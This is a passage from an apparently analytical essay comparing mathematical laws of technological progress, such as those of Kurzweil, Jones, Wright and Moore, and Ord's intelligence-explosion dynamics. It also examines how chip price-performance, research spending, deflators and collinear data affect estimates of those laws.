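The technology already had some level A(0) at the start. If that level counts as the product of earlier spending, it can go into the stock as an opening balance, and the equation becomes A^β = β · θ · Q. In logarithms,

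ln A = constant + (1/β) · ln Q

This is the log-linear equation with b equal to 0 and c equal to 1/β. A β of 0.2 corresponds to an elasticity of 5. When λ is 1, the choice between the Jones law and the log-linear equation depends on whether b is zero, that is, on whether a technology would keep improving after all spending on it stopped.

A budget takes time to affect the stock. If yearly spending grows at a constant rate s, the stock eventually grows at s too, and performance grows at b + c · s. If yearly spending is constant, the stock's growth rate falls towards zero and performance's growth rate falls towards b, sooner if the stock depreciates.

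*How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) derives the same relationship for production that fluctuates randomly around steady growth. Cumulative production grows at the same average rate as yearly production but more smoothly, since one good or bad year changes the total little. It is therefore almost an exponential function of time, so Wright's law and a simple time trend give similar forecasts. Wright's law can do noticeably better only where production growth has varied a great deal.

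### A budget freeze under each law

The table shows the long-run shape of performance under each law for three paths of spending. In the last column, spending is double-exponential.

| Law | Constant spending | Exponential spending | Accelerating spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Exponential | Double-exponential | Faster than double-exponential |
| Jones, with β above 0 | Power law, with growth fading towards zero | Exponential, at λ · s / β | Double-exponential |
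| Log-linear, with b above 0 | Exponential, at b | Exponential, at b + c · s | Double-exponential |

Under all three laws, growth can change from double-exponential to exponential, but the change in spending that causes this depends on the law. Under Kurzweil's law, it happens when spending stops growing. Under the other two, it happens when spending goes from accelerating to growing at a steady rate, and budgets may still be rising quickly at that point. So an analyst who sees the bend in a performance chart and looks for a budget freeze in the same year could be looking for the wrong event.

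This example shows how much the laws' predictions can differ. Suppose spending grows at 3% a year for 40 years, reaching 3.3 times its starting level, and then stays constant. Under Kurzweil's law, let the starting growth rate be 0.2 a year. For the Jones law, let λ be 1 and β be 0.2, with growth already at its long-run rate of 0.03/0.2, or 0.15. For the log-linear equation, let b be 0.09 and c be 2, which also gives a growth rate of 0.15 if the stock has been growing at 3% a year and does not depreciate. The table lists the doubling times in years.

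| Year | Yearly spending | Kurzweil | Jones | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 10.2 | 5.9 |

Under Kurzweil's law the growth rate rises from 0.2 to 0.66 by year 40 and then stays constant. The freeze ends the acceleration and does nothing else. Under the Jones law the growth rate holds at 0.15 for 40 years. Counting t from the freeze, it then falls as

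g(t) = 0.15 / (1 + 0.03 · t)

so it has halved after 33 years and keeps falling. Under the log-linear equation it also falls, but never below 0.09, which corresponds to a doubling time of 7.7 years.

The budget freeze is much harder to see in Jones-type data than in Kurzweil-type data. Under Kurzweil's law, performance after ten years is a third of what continued budget growth would have produced, and after twenty years it is less than a hundredth. Under the Jones law, it is only 17% lower after ten years, a gap that would be easy to miss in historical data, and about half as high after twenty.

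A one-off increase in the budget also has different effects under the two laws. Suppose that spending doubles overnight and then continues to grow at 3%. Under Kurzweil's law the growth rate of the technology depends on the level of spending, so it is twice what it would have been in every later year, and the gain in performance grows without limit. Under the Jones law the growth rate doubles at first but gradually returns to 0.15 over several decades, because in the long run it depends on how fast spending grows. By then performance is 2 to the power λ/β, or 32, times higher than it would have been, and it keeps that lead.

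The exponents decide how much any of this matters in practice, and estimating them takes data on both performance and spending.

### When performance drives spending

The equations so far treat spending as independent of results, but real budgets respond to results because better machines bring in more sales. Sandberg objects to Kurzweil's model on these grounds. He sees no clear reason why the resources for computation should grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of what happens to knowledge, when knowledge also makes the economy richer. Kurzweil himself argues in his 2001 essay that people put more resources into developing a technology as it becomes more effective, but his equation for N leaves this out.

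The double exponential in Kurzweil's model depends on the assumption that spending, N, grows steadily and independently of knowledge, W. If N is instead proportional to W, then dW/dt is proportional to W², so the growth rate of knowledge rises in proportion to W, and W becomes infinite at a finite date.

The Jones law allows some feedback from performance to spending without hyperbolic growth, because β offsets it. If each 1% gain in performance raises research spending by φ%, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ · φ − β). Growth is exponential when λ · φ equals β, slower when λ · φ is smaller and hyperbolic when it is larger. In the worked example, spending rose by 3% a year while performance grew at a rate of 0.15, so spending rose 0.2% for every 1% gain in performance. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, λ · φ equals β. The first forty years would therefore look the same whether spending was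 driving performance or the reverse.

An early model has this kind of feedback even when the budget is fixed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that machines could one day do the work of computer scientists. The size of the research community, people and machines together, is c. Computing power per dollar is x, and R is the yearly spending on machine researchers:

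dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Each year's money adds machines to the research community, and a larger community makes the price of computing power fall faster. Solomonoff set the constant A so that the original human community would double x every four years. Even with constant spending, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. With R equal to 1, an annual budget that would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, this takes a little over four and a half years. At a hundredth of that budget, it takes about 21 years. The time changes much less than proportionally with the budget because most of the growth comes from the feedback. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before that date.

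A budget freeze has different effects in Solomonoff's model and Kurzweil's. In Kurzweil's model, only the computing power bought with this year's budget speeds up research. In Solomonoff's, machines bought in earlier years keep working, so the stock of researchers grows even on a fixed budget.

### Moravec's equations

The roboticist Hans Moravec studied feedback with even simpler equations and no spending term. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer performance:

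V = exp(W)

If a fixed number of people work at a steady pace without help from computers, knowledge grows linearly. In his units dW/dt = 1, so V = exp(t), an ordinary Moore's law. Kurzweil's law with N held fixed leads to the same equation for performance, but through a different mechanism, because here the computers contribute nothing to the research.

If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, with time counting up to zero, and performance becomes infinite at t = 0. Moravec thought it most realistic to combine the two, with people continuing at their steady pace while computers gradually overtake them:

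dW/dt = 1 + V

V = 1 / (exp(−t) − 1)

The growth rate in this case is 1 + V, so growth is almost perfectly exponential while V is small. For example, a technology that doubles every two years on human effort alone has a growth rate of 0.35 per year. About 14 years before the date of infinite performance, its growth rate is still less than 1% above 0.35. About three years before that date, it has risen to 0.55. The equation doesn't change over this period, but a long record of steady exponential growth would give almost no hint that it leads to infinite performance.

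Moravec considered V = exp(W) too optimistic, because new ideas often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them. He tried weaker versions. If V = exp(√W), performance still becomes infinite. If V = W, growth is only exponential. If V = W², performance again becomes infinite. He used this last version for the case in which the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Sandberg found this same feedback missing from Kurzweil's model.

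In 1999 Moravec could not say what happens between W and W². He settled the question four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that any power above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, which only moves further into the future as the power approaches 1. But he also found a law between the exponential and all of these powers:

dx/dt = x · (1 + ln x)

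x(t) = exp(exp(t) − 1)

This is a double exponential with no spending term. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also derives this law in a second way, which it justifies by a network effect. If a network of n users is worth about ln n to each of them, its total value is n · ln n, which grows slightly faster than n. Kurzweil preferred the double exponential to laws that lead to infinity because he could not see how finite matter and energy could hold infinite knowledge.

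So there are two explanations for a double exponential. In his main derivation, growth accelerates because spending rises. In the second, it accelerates because knowledge becomes more productive as it accumulates. With suitable constants, the two produce exactly the same curve. The spending-driven curve satisfies

g = g₀ + s · ln(V / V₀)

and a feedback law can have this equation as well, with s as a property of the network instead of the growth rate of the budget. As long as spending keeps growing at s, no performance data can tell them apart. A freeze would, because the spending-driven curve would straighten on a logarithmic chart and the other would continue to bend upwards.

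### How strong feedback has to be

The philosopher Toby Ord has given a general rule for such laws. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is concerned with AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any quantity whose rate of increase depends on its own level:

dA/dt = f(A)

Growth is faster than exponential if f(A)/A, the growth rate, rises without limit as A grows. Whether A also becomes infinite at a finite date depends on how long the whole climb takes. A small step dA takes dA/f(A) years, so the time from A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these steps:

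t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the sum is finite, A reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls this singular growth, which includes hyperbolic growth. A must double infinitely many times to reach infinity, and the total time is finite only if the doublings shorten quickly enough. The table starts from A = 2 and uses the first doubling time as the unit of time.

| f(A) | Time taken by the first four doublings | Shape | Infinite at a finite date? |
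|---|---|---|---|
| √A | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | Quadratic | No |
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Exponential | No |
| A · ln A | 1, 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 | Double-exponential | No |
| A · (ln A)² | 1, 0.33, 0.17, 0.10 | Singular, faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| A² | 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | Hyperbolic | Yes |

In the double-exponential row, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum has no limit. In the rows below it, they shrink faster and their sum is finite, so A reaches infinity at a finite date. A very small change to the equation can determine whether this happens. Multiplying A · ln A by ln(ln A) gives a triple exponential, which still never reaches infinity, but raising ln(ln A) to any power above 1 makes A reach infinity at a finite date.

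Economists normally write f(A) as a power of A, which makes all faster-than-exponential growth hyperbolic. Ord points out that this is a consequence of the chosen formula. He also shows that the outcome depends on f over its whole range, so measurements over a limited range cannot prove whether a process will become infinite. Rising growth rates alone are weak evidence that it will. If a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continues, it grows as an exponential of t², which is slower than a double exponential.

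### Improvement in generations

All of these equations assume that better technology speeds up research immediately. In reality engineers have to design a new chip, manufacture it and put it to use before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, and replaces the continuous equation with steps:

A(n + 1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If every generation takes the same time, A cannot become infinite at a finite date, however steep f is. Only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. With f(A) = A², which gives a hyperbola in continuous time, each generation roughly squares A once A is large. The number of digits in A then roughly doubles every generation, which is double-exponential growth. Whether growth is hyperbolic or double-exponential, which historical records do not settle, may therefore depend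 on whether product cycles can keep getting shorter.

Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to be finite. If the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years. The size of each generation's improvement hardly matters, as long as the improvements do not add up to a finite total. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall this far. Some loops in AI development, such as rewriting the software tools around a model, take seconds, but designing a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips takes decades.

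He expects generation times to shorten for a while and then reach a floor. If each generation multiplies performance by the same factor, growth is faster than exponential while generation times are falling, and approaches a steady exponential as they near the floor. This shift needs no change in spending. Budgets would keep rising through it, whereas under Kurzweil's law they would have to level off at that point.

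## Measuring performance and spending

Testing any of these laws requires a performance series and a spending series. To build them, an analyst must choose which chips, speed, price and budget to count. Some of these choices can add a bend to a trend or remove one before anyone fits a model.

### Records and average purchases

The historical series follow record-setting devices, but most money goes to other products. Epoch AI therefore weights AI chips by what customers spend on them. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it calculates

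performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

The sums cover 24 chips. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly values gives growth of 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters is about 40% a year.

Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Their share of spending rose from 20% in late 2024 to 60% by mid-2025. Most of the three-year gain came from this one change of product, so it is weak evidence for a long-run growth rate.

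In the same data, a series of record performance per dollar would be flat over the five quarters in which the average more than doubled. Google's TPU v6e set the record when it first appeared in the third quarter of 2024, and no chip beat it before the end of 2025.

The average has its own weakness, because it can change when buyers change what they buy, even if the technology stays the same. American trade restrictions, for example, lowered it by leading Nvidia to design the H20, a weakened chip for export that delivers about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. In the second quarter of 2024, the H20 accounted for 10% of spending, and the average would have been about 8% higher without it.

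Older data show the same sensitivity. In a study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI counted each model once, regardless of sales. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years across all models, every 2.95 years among the best models of each month, and every 2.07 years among those that AI researchers used. Epoch AI suspected that the last figure partly reflected laboratories spending more on top processors over time. If so, rising spending affected a series that appears to measure only performance.

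Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, also gave each model equal weight. They fitted an exponential to each property of 102 Nvidia data-centre processors released from 2007 to 2025. Calculations per second with 16-bit numbers grew by 62% a year, launch prices by 15% and performance per dollar by 41%. Among only the fastest processors of each year, speed and prices both grew faster, and performance per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly.

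| Source | Years | What counts | Yearly growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip sales | 2023–2025 | Every dollar spent on AI chips | 49% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | Every Nvidia data-centre model | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | Every Nvidia data-centre model | 31% |
| Epoch AI, processor models | 2006–2021 | Every model, 32-bit | 33% |
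| Epoch AI, processor models | 2006–2021 | Best model of each month, 32-bit | 26% |

Part of the gap between the two highest figures comes from Epoch AI's adjustment for inflation, which Del Sozzo and colleagues did not make. Without it, Epoch AI's 49% becomes 45%, a growth rate of 0.37 a year against 0.34 for Del Sozzo and colleagues. The remaining difference is well within Epoch AI's margin of error, and may come from the different years, the weighting, or Epoch AI's inclusion of chips by Google, Amazon and others. Prices are a weak point in both datasets. Large customers negotiate in private, and Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their processors from the per-dollar figures because they could find no price.

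### Peak speed, benchmarks and precision

All the figures in the table use peak speed, the most calculations per second that a chip could perform in theory. This would not affect the growth rate if real programs always ran at, say, half the peak, but it overstates growth if they fall further behind the peak over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which processors can fetch data from memory grew by 23% a year, compared with 62% for 16-bit calculation speed. Per dollar, the two rates were 8% and 41%. For a program limited by how fast it can fetch data, performance per dollar would therefore double about every nine years, while peak performance per dollar doubles about every two.

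Benchmarks avoid this problem by timing real programs. The best-known set for ordinary processors comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Flamm (2019), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, found that the scores of Intel's desktop processors on SPEC's integer programs rose by 58% a year in 1995–2000, by about a third in 2000–2004 and by 17% in 2005–2016. But SPEC replaced its test set in 2000 and again in 2006, so a long series has to join scores that are not directly comparable, and the joins fall close to the dates when growth slowed.

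Reducing numerical precision can inflate a trend, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a processor's speed. According to "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, the performance of the company's chips grew a thousandfold between 2016 and 2024. The first chip in that comparison used 16-bit numbers, while the last used 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros, which doubles the theoretical speed again. Shorter numbers thus account for a factor of about four and the shortcut for two, leaving a factor of about 125 from other improvements. Excluding both lowers the growth rate from 0.86 to 0.60 a year, and numbers can hardly get much shorter than four bits.

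Epoch AI corrects for precision by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits per operation. This works less well when a maker favours one format. Nvidia's B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its performance in bit-operations per second is still more than 50% higher at 4 bits.

Measuring speed at a single precision still leaves some jumps. Nvidia's processors had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for earlier processors. The new circuits, and the matrix circuits that followed a year later, raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Spread over eighteen years, a tenfold step adds roughly 0.13 to a yearly growth rate of about 0.5. Anyone who projects the fitted line forward assumes that more such steps will come.

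Many scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top processors peaked in 2022 and then fell, because the company gave the chip area to AI arithmetic. Over the same three years, buyers running these simulations saw performance decline while buyers running AI saw it improve rapidly.

### Price and production cost

A price includes the seller's margin as well as the production cost. The growth rate of price-performance therefore equals the growth rate of performance per dollar of production cost, minus the growth rate of the ratio of price to cost. Suppose a maker's margin rises from 50% to 75% of the price over two years. The price then rises from twice the production cost to four times the production cost, which lowers the growth rate of price-performance by 0.35 a year. If performance per dollar of production cost grows at 0.35 a year over the same period,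 price-performance doesn't improve at all, even though production does.

Epoch AI's chip data mix selling prices with production costs. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes a high margin. It values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, because until recently neither sold its chips to outsiders. This difference explains part of the TPU v6e's roughly 2.5-fold lead in performance per dollar over Nvidia's newest chip in the data. If outside customers start to buy many of Google's chips at a higher price, measured price-performance could fall even if the chips don't change.

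Production cost would be the better guide to technology, but makers seldom publish it. Flamm compared two charts of manufacturing cost per transistor that Intel showed its investors. In the 2012 chart, the decline in cost slowed from close to 30% a year in the early 2000s to about 18% a year after 2007. The 2015 chart covers largely the same years, but in it the cost fell by only 12% to 18% a year up to 2012, and then slightly faster. Flamm thinks Intel had probably stopped counting the transistors on real chips and switched to a theoretical density.

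### The dispute over microprocessor prices

The largest disagreement about a change in the growth trend concerns microprocessors, the main processors of personal computers. According to the official American producer price index, their prices fell by almost half each year in the early 2000s but by only a few per cent a year after 2010. This could mean either that progress had nearly stopped or that the index was failing to measure it.

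The index most likely uses the matched-model method. Statisticians compare each chip's price with its price a month earlier, average the changes, and link the monthly averages into a chain. The method relies on older chips getting cheaper when better ones arrive. Suppose a new chip is 50% faster than an existing $300 chip and also sells for $300. The index falls if the maker cuts the old chip's price to $200, but doesn't change if the old chip stays at $300, even though a dollar now buys 50% more speed.

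Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, showed that Intel had moved from the first practice to the second. It cut the list price of every chip launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year. For chips launched between 2004 and 2009 the share was about 60%, and for later ones about 20%. They therefore used a hedonic regression, which estimates what buyers pay for quality. In simplified form, for each pair of neighbouring years:

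ln(price) = a + b · ln(speed) + d · D + error

D is 0 in the earlier year and 1 in the later one, so d is the change in the logarithm of price for a chip of given speed. The estimate uses SPEC scores to measure speed and includes only prices from a chip's first four quarters, before its list price could become stale. By this estimate, prices fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell 6% a year. Over four years, price-performance rises almost ninefold at the first rate and 28% at the second.

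Flamm also ran hedonic regressions on Intel's list prices, but he used all the prices and compared neighbouring months. He included a chip's features, such as clock speed, number of cores, memory and power consumption, instead of a benchmark score, and used a separate constant for each chip design. The table shows yearly price declines. The last column gives Byrne and colleagues' averages for 2000–2004, 2004–2009 and 2009–2013, each beside Flamm's nearest period.

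| Period | Official index | Flamm | Byrne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2001 – Apr 2004 | 47% | 50% | 42% |
| Apr 2004 – Jan 2006 | 25% | 10% | 46% |
| Jan 2006 – Jan 2009 | 29% | 35% | 46% |
| Jan 2009 – Nov 2010 | 11% | 13% | 42% |
| Nov 2010 – Jul 2014 | 4% | 3.5% | 42% |

Flamm's main objection is to using speed as the only measure of a chip's quality. Features such as cache memory also affect what a chip costs to make, and leaving them out can bias the result. He simulated a market in which every chip became $10 cheaper, and a regression that measured quality by speed alone estimated a $75 fall. He also cites two other economists, Sawyer and So, who reproduced the fast decline with early prices and benchmark scores but found a far slower one once they added chip features. Using early prices is also a drawback because Intel sells most of its chips after the first year.

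He then tested whether Intel's list prices had stopped reflecting actual prices because large customers were getting bigger secret discounts on older chips. Internet retail prices for 163 processors followed list prices the same way after 2006 as before. This is evidence against such discounts, though his retail data end in 2010. The matched-model method still fails whenever old chips' prices don't change, even if those prices are genuine.

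Flamm's regression may have a similar weakness. It gives each design its own constant, which absorbs any advantage a new design has over older ones at the same price. The estimated price change then comes only from designs on sale in both months. If progress comes through new designs while the prices of old ones stay the same, the regression will record very little of it. This would explain why Flamm's index stays so close to his matched-model index, which fell by 2.3% a year after November 2010.

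A simpler calculation avoids both regressions. Byrne and colleagues report that SPEC scores rose by 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, while the average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year in both periods. Speed per dollar therefore grew at about 0.46 a year in the first period and 0.37 in the second. With Flamm's score for single integer programs, the later rate would be about 0.27. Growth did slow, but much less than in the official index. The hedonic estimate of 42% is higher than this calculation implies, perhaps because the regression values speed at its market premium, and the price of a chip can rise more than in proportion to its speed. Plain speed per dollar is more suitable for testing a law of price-performance.

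In the Newswise press release *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, Byrne and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain why computer prices had fallen so slowly if the processors inside were getting cheaper so fast. Flamm notes that Intel set out to raise its profit margins from about 2010, when its rival AMD had become a weaker competitor. Some of the slowdown in price declines may therefore reflect weaker competition rather than technology.

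### Which spending each law needs

Research budgets measure the effort that goes into better chips. The Jones law uses yearly research spending, while the log-linear equation uses the accumulated stock. Companies usually count the design of individual products as research, and spending on design has grown quickly. Flamm cites an estimate that designing one advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. Money spent designing a single product probably adds less to general knowledge than the same amount spent on a new manufacturing process.

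Factory investment pays for the capacity to make chips. It affects how many are made and their production cost, but none of the three equations has a term for it. Excluding it from research spending misses some research, because equipment makers recover their research costs through the price of their machines. But including all of it would also count the cost of extra production lines as research.

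Kurzweil's law requires data on buyers' spending, which can change very differently from research budgets. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold from early 2023 to late 2025, and chip makers cannot have expanded their research staff that fast. Adding the three kinds of spending together would count some money twice, since buyers' money pays for both the research and the factories.

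Wright's law predicts price-performance from cumulative production, which can safely be counted in chips but not in computing capacity. Capacity equals spending multiplied by price-performance, so using it would put price-performance on both sides of the equation, and the two sides would rise together even if experience had no effect.

### Deflators and lags

Spending figures need adjusting for inflation, and the choice of deflator can change the result as much as the choice of data. Dividing spending by general prices shows what else the money could have bought, while dividing it by researchers' wages shows roughly how many researchers it could employ. The second measure is closer to research effort in the Jones law.

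Suppose a research budget grows at 0.06 a year, general prices at 0.02 and researchers' wages at 0.04. The budget then grows at 0.04 when deflated by general prices but at only 0.02 when deflated by wages. If performance grows steadily at 0.35, the estimate of λ/β, the returns to research in the Jones law, is 8.75 with the price deflator and 17.5 with the wage deflator. If the budget only keeps up with general prices, the number of researchers falls by about 2% a year, so the "constant spending" case of the previous section no longer applies.

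Wages are not a perfect deflator either, because laboratories also buy equipment, materials and computing. Deflating the computing part by the price of computing power would be a mistake, because research spending would then appear to rise whenever chips improved, making it circular to use spending to explain performance.

Research also takes time to reach the market. If L is the delay in years, performance in year t depends on spending in year t − L. While spending grows at a constant rate s, the choice of L makes no difference to the fit, because spending L years ago is always the same fraction, exp(−s · L), of spending today. The choice matters once the growth rate of spending changes. Suppose budgets stop growing in 2000 and new research takes four years to reach products. An analyst who assumes no delay will find four years of growth that the flat budget doesn't explain, then a slowdown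 in 2004 with no change in spending, and both would look like changes in the law.

The choice of performance series also affects when a bend appears. A record series counts a chip from its launch, while a sales-weighted series counts it gradually as people buy it. Flamm quotes evidence from an antitrust case that Intel takes three to five quarters to build up production of a new processor, so using purchases instead of launches can delay a bend by about a year.

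### Building a stock of spending

To turn yearly spending R into a stock K, economists usually add each year's spending to what is left of the old stock:

K(t) = (1 − δ) · K(t − 1) + R(t)

The depreciation rate δ is the share of the stock that becomes obsolete each year. The formula needs a starting value, and nobody observes one, because research began long before the data did. The usual solution is to assume that spending had already been growing at a steady yearly rate s. The stock just before the first year of data is then

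K(0) = R(1) / (s + δ)

Suppose spending is 100 in year 1, grows by 5% a year until year 20 and then stays constant. The starting stock is 100/0.20, or 500, with 15% depreciation and 2,000 without depreciation. The table shows how fast the stock grows from each of these starting values and from zero.

| Depreciation | Starting stock | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 25 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
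| 15% | 500 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 15% | 0 | 20.1% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| None | 2,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| None | 0 | 28.2% | 14.1% | 8.3% | 5.9% | 4.5% |

Starting from zero makes the stock seem to grow very fast at first and then slow down, although spending grew by 5% every year. If the first row is correct and performance always grows twice as fast as the stock, the true elasticity is 2. An analyst who starts from zero would instead estimate about 0.5 in year 5 and 1.9 in year 20, and might conclude that research had become nearly four times as productive. The error fades within about twenty years with 15% depreciation, but is still large after thirty years if there is no depreciation.

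The depreciation rate also determines how sharply a budget freeze bends the trend. With 15% depreciation, the stock has almost stopped growing ten years after the freeze, but with no depreciation it still grows by 3.3% a year. The same performance data could therefore fit an unchanged law at one rate and require a change of law at the other.

Independent evidence on the right depreciation rate is weak. Flamm cites a study by Li and Hall, which found that semiconductor research had depreciated more slowly since 2000, though the estimates were imprecise. He takes this as a sign that innovation had slowed, with new ideas replacing old ones less often. But if the depreciation rate depends on the pace of innovation, it cannot be an independent input to a model of that pace. Such estimates also usually measure how fast research loses its value to the company that paid for it. An outdated manufacturing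 process may earn its owner nothing while engineers throughout the industry still use what they learned from it.

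## Estimating the effects of time and spending separately

In the log-linear equation, b measures the improvement that comes with time and c the effect of accumulated spending. A forecaster who expects budgets to level off needs both, but historical data often give only their combined effect. Suppose the stock of spending has always grown at a constant rate q, so that ln Q = ln Q₀ + q · t. The equation becomes

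ln y = (a + c · ln Q₀) + (b + c · q) · t

Time is the only variable left, so a regression can estimate only its coefficient, b + c · q. If that sum is 0.40 and the stock grew at 0.10 a year, b = 0.40 with c = 0 fits exactly as well as b = 0 with c = 4. A budget freeze would not affect growth under the first pair of values, but would make it fade towards zero under the second. More years of the same steady growth would not help to distinguish them.

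### Why Wright's law and Moore's law coincide

Devendra Sahal pointed out the same problem for Wright's law in 1979. Theodore Wright had found in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by 20% each time the total number built doubled. With C as the cost of one unit and Z as cumulative production, his law is

C = B · Z^(−w)

A 20% fall per doubling means that 2^(−w) is 0.8, so w is about 0.32.

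Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall exponentially with time:

C = C₀ · exp(−m · t)

Now suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that Z = Z₀ · exp(r · t). Solving for time gives t = ln(Z / Z₀) / r, and putting this into Moore's law gives

C = C₀ · (Z / Z₀)^(−m/r)

This is Wright's law with w equal to m/r. Two exponential trends are enough to produce a perfect experience curve (a plot of cost against cumulative production), even if production had no effect on cost.

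Real data follow Sahal's formula closely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* estimated the two growth rates and the exponent separately for 51 technologies. The table shows four of them.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost (m) | Yearly growth in cumulative production (r) | m/r | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
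| Hard disks | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The formula also held when *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* measured effort by patents in 28 fields and by revenue for integrated circuits. The exponent depended on the measure of effort, so an elasticity estimated this way partly reflects how fast the chosen measure grew.

Fluctuations in production could in principle separate the two laws, but they largely disappear in the cumulative total. If yearly output grows at an average rate g and its growth rate has standard deviation σ, the growth rate of cumulative production has a standard deviation of roughly σ · √tanh(g/2). When g is 0.10 a year, this is less than a quarter of σ. A stock of research spending is smooth for the same reason.

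### How much information collinear data contain

Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the damage. If two explanatory variables have a correlation of ρ, then n observations separate their effects about as well as

n · (1 − ρ²)

observations of uncorrelated variables would. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 observations are worth 19. At 0.99, they are worth two.

They applied the rule to the Jones law, which becomes a straight-line regression after taking logarithms:

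ln g = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln I

Nicholas Bloom and other economists collected yearly figures for the United States from 1948 to 2014. They measured the level of technology, A, by total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) and research effort, I, by the number of researchers. The logarithms of the two series have a correlation of about 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations give an effective sample of about three.

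The regression also fails when productivity falls, as it did between 1976 and 1983, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. Erdil and colleagues therefore estimated a version of the law with random shocks by choosing the parameter values that made the observed data most probable. Their best estimates were 5.42 for β (standard error 2.51) and 1.33 for λ (standard error 0.82). They could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity.

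The ratio λ/β is much easier to estimate. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of about 0.27. The full model gave 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056 assuming λ is positive. That assumption matters because the two growth rates would have a ratio even if research effort had no effect on productivity.

The ratio λ/β may be enough to forecast growth if research budgets keep growing as before, but it is not enough if they are frozen. In the earlier worked example, λ/β was 5 and the technology grew at 0.15 a year. After a freeze, the growth rate halves in 1/(0.15 · β) years. That is 33 years if β is 0.2 and λ is 1, but 67 years if β is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, even though both pairs have a ratio of 5 and fit the earlier data equally well.

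### Forecasting contests

Comparing forecasts might separate two explanations that a regression cannot. Nagy and colleagues made such a comparison in their 2013 study, using the costs and production of 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. Like Kott and colleagues, they fitted each law to earlier data and tested its forecasts on later data. They tested Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, a law based on yearly production, a law based on both yearly and cumulative production, and Nordhaus's combination of time with cumulative production.

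Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's law did somewhat worse at long horizons, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Nagy and colleagues dropped the combined law from their comparison because it performed so badly. The law has the same form as the log-linear equation, with production in place of spending. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts had large, erratic errors, which they took as a sign of overfitting. Collinearity can cause this. In the opening example, b = −0.6 with c = 10 also gives a growth rate of 0.40 while the stock grows at 0.10. If the stock's growth slips to 0.08, the forecast growth rate falls to 0.20 with these coefficients but stays at 0.40 with b = 0.40 and c = 0.

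Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the time-only forecast on a firmer statistical footing, using 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year adds a fixed trend and a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. In its simplest form, this makes the variance of the logarithmic forecast error

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

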